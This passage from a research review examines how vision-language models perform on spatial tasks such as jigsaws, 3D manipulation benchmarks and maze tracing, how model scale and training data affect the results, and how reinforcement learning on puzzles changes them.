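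The models were also told how many pieces were in the right place. A solver can use this count to keep good swaps and undo bad ones without understanding the picture. For example, if a swap raises the count by two, both pieces must now be correct. But GPT-5.2 must have been matching the pictures to solve 3×3 puzzles, because it needed only 2.9 turns on average, too few for the counts alone to explain its success. Each count has nine possible values (eight correct is impossible), so three counts can distinguish at most 729 cases, but nine pieces can be arranged in 362,880 ways.

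Matching pieces to a finished picture and receiving feedback probably made the puzzles much easier. GPT-5.2 solved 40% of the 4×4 puzzles, whereas the newer GPT-5.5 solved almost none of JigShape's straight-cut puzzles of the same size, where it had no finished picture and gave only one answer. The comparison is rough because the photographs and models differ.

The failure on 5×5 puzzles is harder to explain. GPT-5.2 used all 20 turns on every puzzle and finished with fewer than 12 of the 25 pieces correct on average. It could make several swaps per turn, and any 5×5 puzzle can be solved in 24 swaps or fewer, so the turn limit didn't make the task impossible. The count also showed that the puzzle was still unsolved, but GPT-5.2 could not find and fix the errors.

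Smaller pieces may partly explain this. The project reduced each picture to 512 pixels on its shorter side, so a piece measures about 170 pixels on its shorter side in a 3×3 puzzle and 100 in a 5×5 puzzle. In the 5×5 puzzle, the model also had to name the right cell among 25. Difficulty tracking many constraints would not explain the result very well, since the solver can check each piece on its own.

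These figures come from only 20 pictures, so Gemini's two solved 5×5 puzzles don't show that it is better than GPT-5.2. A model with a true success rate of 10% would solve none of 20 puzzles about 12% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini ran at low reasoning effort, and neither could solve even 3×3 puzzles with reasoning turned off. In informal trials, high effort improved results by up to about 10%, but one puzzle could use about a million tokens.

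### Writing code to examine the picture

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on ActiveVision as coding agents, which could write programs, run them on the picture and look at the results. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.4% to 24.7%. All three agents still scored far below people and took 12 to 15 minutes per question.

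Code helped most with comparisons, where a program can cut out one shape and measure it against the others. The agents got 43% to 66% of those questions right. On the tracing tasks, Claude Fable 5 got 10 of 25 right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 3 and GPT-5.5 got 1. None of the agents correctly counted the loops in any tangle.

In one attempt, GPT-5.5 used a sound method but got the wrong answer. The picture showed a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones, and the question asked how many enclosed regions the strands formed. For a connected network without crossings, this equals the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that separated the network from the background by colour, but cracks between the cobblestones made it miscount. It found 56 beads and 67 strands, giving 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The network had 68 beads and 77 strands, so the correct answer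 was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10.

In a maze question, Claude's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a path straight through it. A person might have noticed the mistake by looking at the drawing, but Claude inspected it, wrote that the path never crossed a hedge and submitted the wrong answer. Code can do the measuring, but the model still has to check that the measurements match the picture.

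The gains came from more than code. The agents also opened images 18 to 26 times per question on average, including enlarged crops. Zhang and colleagues did not test enlarged crops without code, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from looking more closely.

### Moving a camera and bumping into things

*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better performance in a simulated 3D world. The tasks include building a brick bridge, turning a rod around in a narrow corridor and fitting tangram pieces into an outline. The model has up to 100 turns to move the camera, zoom in or move objects. When an object hits something, a program stops it, undoes the move if necessary and shows the moment of contact beside the restored scene.

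In this test, published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the 44 hardest tasks, and technical errors ended its runs on the other three. GPT-6 Astra solved 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%. The other seven models averaged 25.6%, and the two weakest did no better than random valid moves, at 6.8%.

The assembly tasks in SpaceAct are its closest match to jigsaws. There were only four, three with tangrams and one with blocks to pack into a box. GPT-6 Astra solved all four, and Claude solved the three it finished. Both did far better than any model in Liu and colleagues' tangram test. The models in SpaceAct are newer, which may explain much of the difference, but the task also suits them better because a program moves the rigid pieces, so the model can't stretch them, and the model can see where each piece ended up.

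Success here does not guarantee success with jigsaws. In AdaLoop's jigsaw test from the same month, Claude Opus 5.5 completed only about half of the standard puzzles.

Shi and colleagues ran further experiments to find out what held the models back. On eight tasks, they first added a written plan, then the plan and exact numerical positions. The table shows success rates in percent, with the average number of collisions per attempt in brackets. The weaker models ranked fifth to eighth overall.

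| Information given | Three strongest models | Four weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.8 (5.2) | 18.8 (21.5) |
| With a plan | 95.5 (5.2) | 43.8 (28.0) |
| With a plan and positions | 100.0 (0.5) | 90.6 (4.6) |

Giving models a plan helped, but they kept hitting objects until they were also given the positions. For the weaker models, about 90% of the plan's effect on scores came from two tasks, a maze and a gear train, where the hard part was finding the right sequence. Shi and colleagues conclude that once a model has a plan, its main difficulty is getting accurate positions from pictures. Their evidence is strong, although they did not test giving models the positions without a plan.

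### What models read and what they must see

ActiveVision and SpaceAct seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether leading models can reason about space, partly because the tests differ in how much information they supply in words or numbers.

| Test | Supplied as text or numbers | Left for the model to see | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby jigsaw, 5×5 | Number of correct pieces, recent moves | Which square each piece matches | 10% |
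| ActiveVision | The question | Every shape, line and crossing | 10.6% |
| ActiveVision with code | Measurements from the model's own programs | Whether the measurements fit the picture | 50.6% |
| SpaceAct | Results of each action, the model's own notes | Positions, with rulers in the scene | 93.2% |

SpaceAct doesn't normally give object positions as text, but its scenes include rulers, so a model can read positions off a scale. The tangled ropes in ActiveVision have no scale, and their curves have no names. SpaceAct also lets a model choose a better viewpoint. When Shi and colleagues locked the camera on eight tasks with hidden parts, the three strongest models' success rate fell from 68.4% to 47.4%.

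Collisions give the models information about the layout, somewhat as touch would. Without pictures, the same models still succeeded in 53.3% of attempts at five tasks, compared with 86.7% with them, while collisions rose from 3.6 to 33.5 per attempt. They did almost as well without pictures on tasks where bumping into things reveals where the obstacles are. On a sliding puzzle and a balancing task, which require seeing the whole layout, success dropped from 83.3% to 16.7%. A high SpaceAct score therefore partly measures how well a model can learn from failed moves.

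Even with feedback, models often repeated their mistakes. Depending on the model, 44% to 71% of collisions were followed by another on the next turn. GPT-5.2 got stuck in a similar way on the 5×5 jigsaws.

No model was tested on both ActiveVision and SpaceAct, and SpaceAct's best models are newer than any in ActiveVision, so some of the gap between 10.6% and 93.2% must reflect progress or the difference in tasks. Comparisons within each test are more reliable. Claude Fable 5 answered 14 times as many ActiveVision questions correctly once it could measure the pictures with code, and the success rate of the weaker models in SpaceAct doubled when the plan also gave positions as numbers.

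### Drawing the answer

Writing a list of positions might itself be an obstacle. A model that generates images could avoid it by drawing the restored picture. *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 20 kinds of task, including scrambled pictures, mazes and sudoku. More than 20 image and video generators received a picture and an instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each final image with a reference answer.

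Even when models could draw their answers, jigsaws were among the tasks that the leading generators did worst on, and success fell steeply as the number of pieces grew. Over all tasks, Google's Nano Banana Pro came first with 46.4% correct, but 95.1% of its images passed for visual quality, so a clean, convincing picture is evidently a poor sign that the generator has solved the problem. The best video generator, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, got 10.1% right.

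A picture is also harder to grade than a list, because a generator can repaint a scene instead of moving its pieces, and the result may look right even though small details have changed. Gemini's judgments matched those of human experts 78.6% of the time, so small differences between generators' scores mean little.

Han and colleagues also had a language model break each task into steps for the generator to draw one by one. This raised GPT-image-1 from 13.4% to 19.7% and the original Nano Banana from 16.3% to 22.3%, but lowered Nano Banana Pro from 46.4% to 40.2%. They suggest that a generator may draw a correct plan wrongly, and that small errors in early pictures carry over into later ones. Intermediate pictures give a model new visual input, but they help only if they are accurate.

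### Which explanations lose ground

Turning reasoning on often helps, and some models can't solve even small puzzles without it. But on questions that depend on fine visual detail, much longer reasoning added little for most models. New views, measurements and feedback helped more, so limited reasoning length can't be the main cause of the failures.

The results also suggest that the models can use spatial information in at least some cases. The weaker models in SpaceAct completed nine out of ten attempts when they had a plan and exact positions, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' results with true maps of rooms. A model's language part may still fail to extract the same layout from visual tokens.

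Difficulty tracking many constraints explains the failures less well in ActiveVision, where models lost a path almost immediately, and in the hobby jigsaws, where they could match pieces one at a time. It remains a possible explanation for ordinary jigsaws. In SpaceAct, models that were given a plan had less planning left to do, so their success is little evidence of how many constraints they can track.

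A better test would describe every jigsaw piece in words and ask a language model to arrange them. Li and colleagues gave a similar description, with each edge listed as "tab", "blank" or "flat", to a conventional solving program but not to a language model. Because some pieces have identical edges, the program probably found arrangements that fit, but not necessarily the original picture. If a language model solved the puzzles from the description but not from the picture, the number of constraints could not explain its failure.

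## Comparisons across model size and training data

Tools, feedback and longer reasoning leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also make the model bigger or train it on more data. If that improves spatial ability the way it has improved object recognition, the failures on small puzzles may not last. The evidence is hard to interpret because "scale" can mean four things:

- the size of the language part, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)
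- the size of the vision encoder
- the amount of training data
- the kind of training data, which often changes when developers collect more of it

A larger model may differ from a smaller one in all four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom disclose any of them, so outsiders can't tell whether a new GPT or Gemini model scores better because of its size. Open models allow more controlled comparisons.

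### Two model families on the same jigsaws

The jigsaw test by Zeng and colleagues included two sizes each of InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, both released in early 2025. The table gives their scores on 2×2 puzzles, in percent.

| Model | Exact match | Piece accuracy | Piece accuracy when no piece starts in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 4.1 | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 3.5 | 25.4 | 21.3 |
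| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 29.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.4 | 47.6 | 40.7 |
| Random answers | 4.1 | 24.9 | 25.2 |

The larger Qwen model solved nearly three times as many puzzles as the smaller one, while both InternVL3 models scored at chance level. The drop between the two InternVL3 models is too small to be meaningful: about five puzzles in 900, if each of the three difficulty levels used all 300 images.

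A bigger encoder can't explain Qwen's improvement, because the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the same encoder dimensions for the 3B, 7B and 72B models. InternVL3's encoder may vary with model size. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that in the previous generation, InternVL2.5, the 8B model had an encoder of 0.3 billion parameters and the 78B model had one of about 6 billion. If InternVL3 kept this arrangement, its jigsaw score stayed the same even though its encoder grew about twentyfold.

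Both pairs are flawed evidence that the language part matters and the encoder doesn't. InternVL3-78B did much better in Lyu and colleagues' test, so it probably had trouble here with the prompt or the answer format, and its score can't show whether a larger encoder helps it identify layout.

Qwen's improvement may also come partly from following instructions better. When every piece started out of place, the 7B model put only 14.4% of pieces in the right position, well below the 25% expected from random answers, so it must often have left pieces where they were. Still, the 72B model placed 40.7% correctly on the same puzzles, far above chance, and it also beat the 7B model in Jigsaw-R1 and in Lyu and colleagues' test. A larger language component seems to help in this family, though the 72B model still failed most four-piece puzzles.

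### A jump that coincided with a larger encoder

In March 2026, Lee, Jang and colleagues compared more sizes in *MultihopSpatial*, testing 37 models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions about photographs. Each question combines up to three conditions. For example, the model might have to find the round cup on someone's right that is furthest away. It must also give the coordinates of a box around the object. A stricter score counts an answer only if it is correct and the area shared by the model's box and the true box is at least 50% of the total area they cover (intersection over union, or IoU).

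The table shows both scores in percent, with the share of correct answers first and the stricter score second. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

| Model | Encoder parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.3 billion | 37.8 / 31.0 | 42.6 / 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4 billion | 38.0 / 31.3 | 41.7 / 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.4 billion | 40.9 / 33.4 | 46.8 / 37.4 |
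| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.4 billion | 41.3 / 34.8 | 45.1 / 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.3 billion | 38.3 / 9.4 | 40.6 / 5.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.3 billion | 39.7 / 7.9 | 38.2 / 11.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.5 billion | 40.8 / 9.7 | 42.1 / 27.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that enlarging only the language part of a model brings limited gains. The exception was InternVL3.5, whose stricter score with reasoning rose from 5.2% at 8B to 27.4% at 38B. The 38B model also has a much larger encoder, so they argue that this kind of spatial reasoning depends critically on encoder capacity.

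But the language part changed along with the encoder, growing from 8.2 to 32.8 billion parameters according to *InternVL3.5* (2025). More importantly, the jump appears only with reasoning turned on. Without reasoning, the same two models scored 9.4% and 9.7%. An encoder that recorded positions better should have helped in both modes. The share of correct answers also barely changed, so nearly all the improvement was in the boxes. The 38B model may have been better at writing usable coordinates after long reasoning.

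Qwen3-VL's scores also suggest that encoder size is not decisive. All four Qwen models beat InternVL3.5-38B on the stricter score, though their encoders are less than a tenth as large. How developers train a model to locate objects may matter more. Alam and colleagues found that the choice of encoder strongly affected spatial scores, but their encoders differed in training method.

The Qwen scores also vary more with model size than Lee and colleagues suggest. With reasoning, the stricter score rose by eight points between the 8B and 32B models, which have the same type of encoder. It fell slightly at 235B, but according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, that model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 32B model uses.

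Gemma 3, from Google, allows a cleaner comparison because all three sizes share one frozen encoder. Its share of correct answers rose modestly, from 28.4% at 4B parameters to 33.1% at 27B, though the larger model is nearly seven times the size. Each of the three gave a correct box for less than 1% of the questions.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) collected 375 cases of inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. In 46 of them, both models had the same vision encoder design, so only the language model differed in size. In another 50, all from InternVL3.5, the larger model's vision encoder was about 20 times as big. Enlarging the language model or the vision encoder therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement on a given task.

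Another approach is to add encoders that specialise in spatial information. *Thinking with Spatial Code for Physical-World Video Reasoning* (2026) combined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with 1.6 billion parameters of encoders taken from SAM2, which outlines objects, and DA3, which estimates depth. The combined model scored 60.8% on VSI-Bench, a test about videos of indoor scenes, compared with 55.1% for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper treats this as evidence that extra parameters help more in a spatial encoder than in the language part of the model. However, the added encoders had already been trained on objects and depth, so the two models also differ in the kind of data they learned from. Another group measured Qwen3-VL-8B at 57.9% on the same test, which would cut the gap by about half.

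### One comparison with coloured dots

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, use pictures that contain nothing a model could recognise, only a set of blue points and a red copy of the set that has been moved, rotated or resized. A typical question asks which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.1% and the 32B version 54.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 77% and 83%. Gazak and colleagues take this to suggest that scale alone does not close the gap, at least for models of this size.

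This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the 32B model was compressed to store each parameter in 4 bits, which can lower accuracy. Gazak and colleagues argue that compression did no general damage, because the model still got 91.5% on one of the easier question types, but it could have hurt accuracy on the harder ones. The average also combines question types with very different results. The 32B model was still at chance, with 48.2%, on questions about the direction of a rotation.

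Two data points are far too few to establish a trend. If every fourfold increase in size added 3.6 points, a model would need hundreds of trillions of parameters to reach 80%. The leading proprietary models already score about 80%, presumably with far fewer parameters. Either the gain from each fourfold increase isn't constant, or something other than size explains the higher scores.

A control experiment by Gazak and colleagues helps explain why a larger language part might add little here. The open models scored about 40 points higher when they received lists of coordinates instead of pictures. The language part could already do most of the reasoning once it had the positions.

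### Spatial questions without pictures

Model size can make a large difference when positions are described in words. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes from scratch and tested them on 15 sets of text-only spatial questions about relative positions, routes, geometry and planning moves. Accuracy rose from 15.41% for the smallest model, which uses 71 million parameters per token, to 44.25% for the largest, which uses 3 billion. The largest model also improved with more training data, from 22.56% after 25 billion tokens to 44.25% after 325 billion.

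A second version of each model trained on the same text but received blank padding in place of every image. These versions improved almost as much with size, from 15.10% to 39.87%. About 86% of the improvement therefore occurred without images, and adding images raised the largest model's score by 4.38 points.

Model size had the clearest effect on long plans. In one task, the model has to list the moves that stack blocks into a tower. The 590-million-parameter model solved 46.70% of the problems with three or four blocks but none of those with five to twelve. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 67.45% of the shorter problems and 16.62% of the longer ones. A larger language model can evidently track more spatial constraints, at least when it is given the starting positions.

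This may not carry over to jigsaws. A text question states the layout exactly, so the model only has to combine facts. With a picture, the model must first extract the facts from visual tokens, and neither a larger language component nor longer reasoning can restore details missing from those tokens.

The range of sizes in *More Than Seeing* is another reason for caution. Its largest model uses fewer parameters per token than the 7-billion-parameter models that do badly on jigsaws, which may already be past the range where added size helps most. The architecture also differs, as its models have no separate image encoder. A single layer turns image patches into tokens, and the main network does the remaining processing. Enlarging such a model also enlarges the part that processes images, so even an improvement on image questions would not show what a larger language component does for Qwen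 or InternVL.

### What captions leave out

More training data may not help if it seldom describes layout. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, attribute this omission to reporting bias, the tendency of people to leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone who posts a photograph of two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would make readers wonder why the side matters.

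Kamath and colleagues searched the training captions of open models for spatial phrases, then checked 100 matches from each collection by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, describe a spatial relation. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%. The share of spatial captions was higher in collections written for training by people or language models, at 4.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.2% for Molmo.

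If 0.1% of captions describe spatial relations, a dataset of two billion captions contains two million of them, and one ten times as large would contain ten times as many. Reporting bias alone therefore doesn't prove that more data is useless. Whether more data helps depends on whether models learn from this small share of captions.

CLIP models apparently don't get better at judging spatial relations when they are larger or trained on more data. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 of them, which varied in size, number of training images (80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. Each of the 412 test photographs showed two household objects, and the model had to choose whether one was on, under, left of or right of the other. More computing power steadily reduced errors on ordinary object recognition but not on this test. The models in their main comparison all scored between 26.0% and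 30.6%, where guessing gives 25%, and the larger ones did no better overall than the smaller ones. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either.

This is good evidence about CLIP, but it doesn't settle the question for complete vision-language models. In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 37.6% at 7B to 61.7% at 13B, a 24-point gain that is hard to reconcile with the title. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3%, more than GPT-4o's 91.5%, so a 7-billion-parameter model was big enough for the task. Kamath and colleagues point out that such models use undisclosed or mixed data, so the cause of their success is unclear.

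Reporting bias is also fairly easy to reduce. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Spatial relations appeared in 8% of captions written under COCO's instructions, which don't mention position, and in 21% of those written under Molmo's, which do. They tested the effect of training on more examples for counting, but not for spatial relations. Raising the share of counting examples from about 7% to 39%, with the same amount of data, improved LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 50.7% to 54.4%.

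### More examples and more variety

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the effects of data quantity and variety. They trained small image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as a digit and its colour, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Quadrupling the number of training images made little difference, and accuracy on new combinations stayed 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. When training covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% for most datasets.

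The test of data quantity was an extreme case, because each digit appeared in only one colour. If every 1 is red and every 2 is blue, a classifier can't learn from the data whether redness is part of being a 1, however many red 1s are added. In a milder case, where each digit appeared in two of three colours, the classifiers' accuracy on handwritten digits still fell by about 78%.

The parallel with captions is plausible because people write "a poster above a bed" far more often than "a bed under a poster", so a model can learn what usually goes where without learning what "above" means. That knowledge would help it put sky at the top of a jigsaw but not choose between two pieces of sky. However, Uselis and colleagues did not test vision-language models or spatial relations of this kind, so their results support the general principle but not any particular figure for jigsaws.

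### Eight million spatial examples

In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 8.5 million questions and answers, most of them about distances, directions and changes of viewpoint, and trained four existing models on them without changing the architecture. The table gives average scores on eight spatial tests, in percent.

| Model | Before | After |
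|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 45.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.6 | 58.1 |
| Bagel-7B | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5 | 58.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.8 | – |

After training, the 2B InternVL3 model scored higher than the original 8B model, so the right data raised scores more than a fourfold increase in size did. The 8B model also gained more from the same data, improving by 15.8 points compared with 9.6 for the 2B model. The difference in gains was greatest on questions that require imagining another viewpoint, and Cai and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn this skill. A larger model may therefore perform little better without suitable training data.

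The averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit. About a third of the 8B model's gain came from one test, MindCube, where its score doubled to 85.7% after training on separate questions from the same source. It could answer 52.5% of those questions correctly without the pictures, while guessing would get 33%. Its score on another test, EmbSpatial, fell by four points. A later version of the model scored 42.3% on MultihopSpatial, only a few points above the original Qwen and InternVL models of its size.

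Gains also shrank as Cai and colleagues added more data, and they doubt that data alone will bring models to human level. On MMSI-Bench, a set of questions about several photographs of a scene, the trained 8B model scored 43.3% and people scored 97.2%.

Much smaller amounts of data can also greatly improve a model's score on a specific test. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,791 questions like those in MultihopSpatial, and its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 62.9%, far above that of the 235B model without this training. It gained only 0.2 to 2.8 points on five other spatial tests. Gazak and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, which raised them to the leading models' average on Sophon. This skill was also narrow, since training on horizontal and vertical grids did not help with questions about circular ones.

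Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts*, trained models to generate special tokens that encode the 3D shape of a scene and the boxes around objects, then to reason with them. This raised InternVL3-8B's score on VSI-Bench by 13.8 points, with no extra modules needed when the model is used. The gain was 4.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.4 for a model that Cai and colleagues had already trained, so the method's benefits partly overlap with those of better data.

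### From "larger models also fail" to "scale cannot fix it"

Larger models' failures aren't enough to show that scale can't solve the problem, though they are often the main reason for thinking so.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of AdaLoop's standard jigsaws, so only some leading models still fail. This weakens the argument that scale doesn't help, which depends on larger models failing. But the success of these two models doesn't prove that scale does help, because their sizes and training data are secret.

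The comparison should also change one thing at a time. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 comparisons come closest, and in both families the model with the larger language component did better. The InternVL comparisons, which include the most striking examples on both sides, probably changed the encoder and the language component together.

The comparison also needs a score that reflects partial progress. Suppose a smaller model judges each of the 12 neighbouring pairs in a 3×3 puzzle correctly 60% of the time, and a larger one 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the smaller model will get all 12 right in 0.2% of puzzles and the larger one in 7%. Both would score poorly on exact match, even though the larger model makes half as many mistakes.

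Trends across the tested sizes also may not continue in larger models. A researcher who stopped at 590 million parameters in the block-stacking task would have concluded that models can't build tall towers. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their curves could change at much larger scales. Encouraging trends, such as LLaVA's improvement between 7B and 13B, are just as uncertain.

The claim that scale isn't enough for spatial reasoning holds only if "scale" excludes changes in the kind of training data. The flat curves are strong evidence that training CLIP-style encoders on more ordinary captions isn't enough. If scale includes adding millions of new spatial examples, the claim is wrong for many spatial tests, although those gains have often been narrow. For the language model alone, the evidence supports a weaker claim that making it larger helps unevenly, often by only a few points.

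## Training models on puzzles

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model solved 83% of 2×2 jigsaws after puzzle training on about 15,600 images. The 72-billion-parameter version, without this training, solved 27% of the same puzzles. Since the smaller model could learn the task, a shortage of parameters does not explain the larger model's low score.

What the small model learned is less clear. It may have learned to work out a layout from its parts, or only to follow the instructions and write a valid answer. It may also have found a shortcut that works for only one kind of puzzle. Tests on larger grids, altered pieces and unrelated visual tasks help distinguish these possibilities.

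### Swapping pieces and looking at the result

The 83% comes from AGILE, a training method by Zeng and colleagues. The model solves a puzzle by writing short pieces of Python code. It keeps the current arrangement as a list, and its code can swap two entries, get a picture of the new arrangement, and crop or enlarge a picture. A program runs the code and returns the picture, or an error message if the code fails.

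Suppose a shuffled photograph of a house has pieces A and B on top and C and D below, and the correct order is B, A, D, C. A successful run could go like this:

1. The roof in A looks like the right-hand end of the roof in B. The model writes `state[0], state[1] = state[1], state[0]`, which swaps the first two entries (Python counts from zero), and asks for a picture.
2. The picture shows a complete roof, but the garden path below it breaks off in the middle. The model swaps the last two pieces and asks for another picture.
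3. The model cuts out the centre, where all four pieces meet, and finds that the lines continue across the joins.
4. It submits B, A, D, C.

The untrained model often wrote code that didn't run, so it first learned by copying 1,600 worked solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zeng and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer and checked every step by hand. The model then learned by reinforcement on the 15,600 pictures, all cut into 2×2 puzzles. It attempted each puzzle eight times, and each attempt earned a reward:

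reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format − 0.05 × steps

Accuracy is 1 if every piece is in the right place and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the model marks its reasoning, code and answer as instructed. A wrong answer always receives the penalty for the maximum number of steps, so stopping early does not improve its score. The training settings allow five turns. If that is the maximum, the three-step run above scores 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.85, and a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05.

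The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same puzzle and makes the above-average ones more likely. If all eight attempts fail in the right format, they all earn −0.05, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This is one reason to train the model to copy solutions first. If attempts are independent, a model that guesses will succeed at least once in eight tries on about 29% of 2×2 puzzles. A model with a 22% success rate, the rate copying achieved, will do so on about 86%.

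The table shows the results in percent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

| Stage | 2×2 exact match | 2×2 piece accuracy | 3×3 exact match | 3×3 piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.5 | 29.4 | 0.4 | 31.1 |
| After copying solutions | 22.0 | 43.8 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 89.0 | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 45.1 |

The model had not yet trained on any 3×3 puzzles, so some of its skill carried over to a larger grid. But much of the 20.8% comes from easy starting positions. The model solved 48.0% of the puzzles that began with seven pieces in place but only 5.0% of those that began with none. Gemini solved 7.0% of the latter.

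It is unclear whether Gemini and the other untrained models had the same commands as the trained model during the jigsaw test. If they had to answer in one go, part of the rise from 9.5% to 82.8% comes from the feedback. The rise from 22.0% to 82.8% is easier to interpret, because the model had already learned the commands when it scored 22.0%.

### From two pieces to three and four

Zeng and colleagues criticise an earlier training experiment, Jigsaw-R1, for its models' low scores on 2×2 puzzles, but those models had practised only on two-piece puzzles.

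Wang and colleagues trained four small open models this way. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it answered directly, with chance levels in brackets. The model had to identify how two of the pieces were related in pair questions, and the whole order in full questions.

| Puzzle | Pair questions | Full questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 50.4 → 98.9 (50) | 30.1 → 99.2 (50) |
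| Three in a row | 49.6 → 65.9 (50) | 17.4 → 30.4 (16.7) |
| Four in a row | 54.2 → 53.9 (50) | 1.5 → 8.6 (4.2) |
| 2×2 | 13.2 → 14.9 (12.5) | 0.5 → 9.0 (4.2) |

The three-piece scores are about what one would expect from a model that can order one of the three pairs and has to guess the rest. It would write the full order correctly one time in three and, by guessing on the other two pairs, answer two thirds of the pair questions correctly. Practice with two pieces did almost nothing to prepare the model for the four pieces of a 2×2 puzzle. That result doesn't rule out teaching 2×2 puzzles with this kind of training, and AGILE's results suggest that it can work.

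The written reasoning seems to have contributed little. Models that answered directly learned roughly as well as models that reasoned first. As Qwen2.5-VL-3B became more accurate, its reasoning matched its answers less often, according to checks by GPT-4.1. InternVL2.5-2B increasingly skipped the reasoning and wrote only the answer. The training probably improved the models' ability to compare pieces more than their ability to reason about them in writing.

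Training on puzzles didn't help every model. Qwen2-VL-2B-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions, learned the answer format but never scored above 50% on two-piece pair questions. Wang and colleagues suspect it would need much longer training.

They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers. They measured Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on four other visual tests. When the model answered directly, reinforcement learning on puzzles raised the average by 3.6 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised it by only 0.3.

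In AGILE, copying solutions first had the opposite effect and improved the final scores on general visual tests. This may be because AGILE's model had to learn a set of commands, while Jigsaw-R1's models only had to give a letter or a few numbers.

### Nine pieces in a single answer

Small models can also learn 3×3 puzzles without tools. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on puzzles made from about 22,000 photographs and tested them on 100 new puzzles. Neither model solved any before training, nor did GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

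The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved after four kinds of training. The last column gives the 7B model's score on RefCOCO, an older test in which the model locates an object from a description.

| Training | Steps for 7B | 3×3 solved, 3B | 3×3 solved, 7B | RefCOCO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 66 | 75 | 89.4 |
| Correct answers only | 400 | 53 | 80 | 32.9 |
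| Answers with reasoning by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70 | 78 | 52.5 |
| Correct solutions from the reinforcement-trained model | 3,000 | 70 | 81 | 81.4 |

With only 100 test pictures, gaps of a few points between methods mean little, but the overall gain is clearly large. The most striking result is in the third row, where the 7B model trained on 6,400 puzzles (16 per step) labeled only with the correct order, then solved four out of five new ones without writing out any intermediate steps. Lack of practice explains the model's weakness before training better than a fixed limit on how many pieces it can keep track of.

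Supervised fine-tuning taught the model quickly but lowered its RefCOCO score, as the table shows. Part of the drop occurred because the model often returned a bare list of numbers, as it would for a jigsaw, when the test expected a labelled box. Reinforcement learning barely lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the training data and less to the algorithm, since the score fell much less after supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a reinforcement-trained model than after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's.

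Reinforcement learning was very slow to show results. Accuracy was still below 5% after 5,472 steps, but with five times as many steps the model solved most of the puzzles. A shorter run might have wrongly suggested that the model couldn't learn the task. The result also shows that models of this size can exceed AGILE's 20.8% on 3×3 puzzles.

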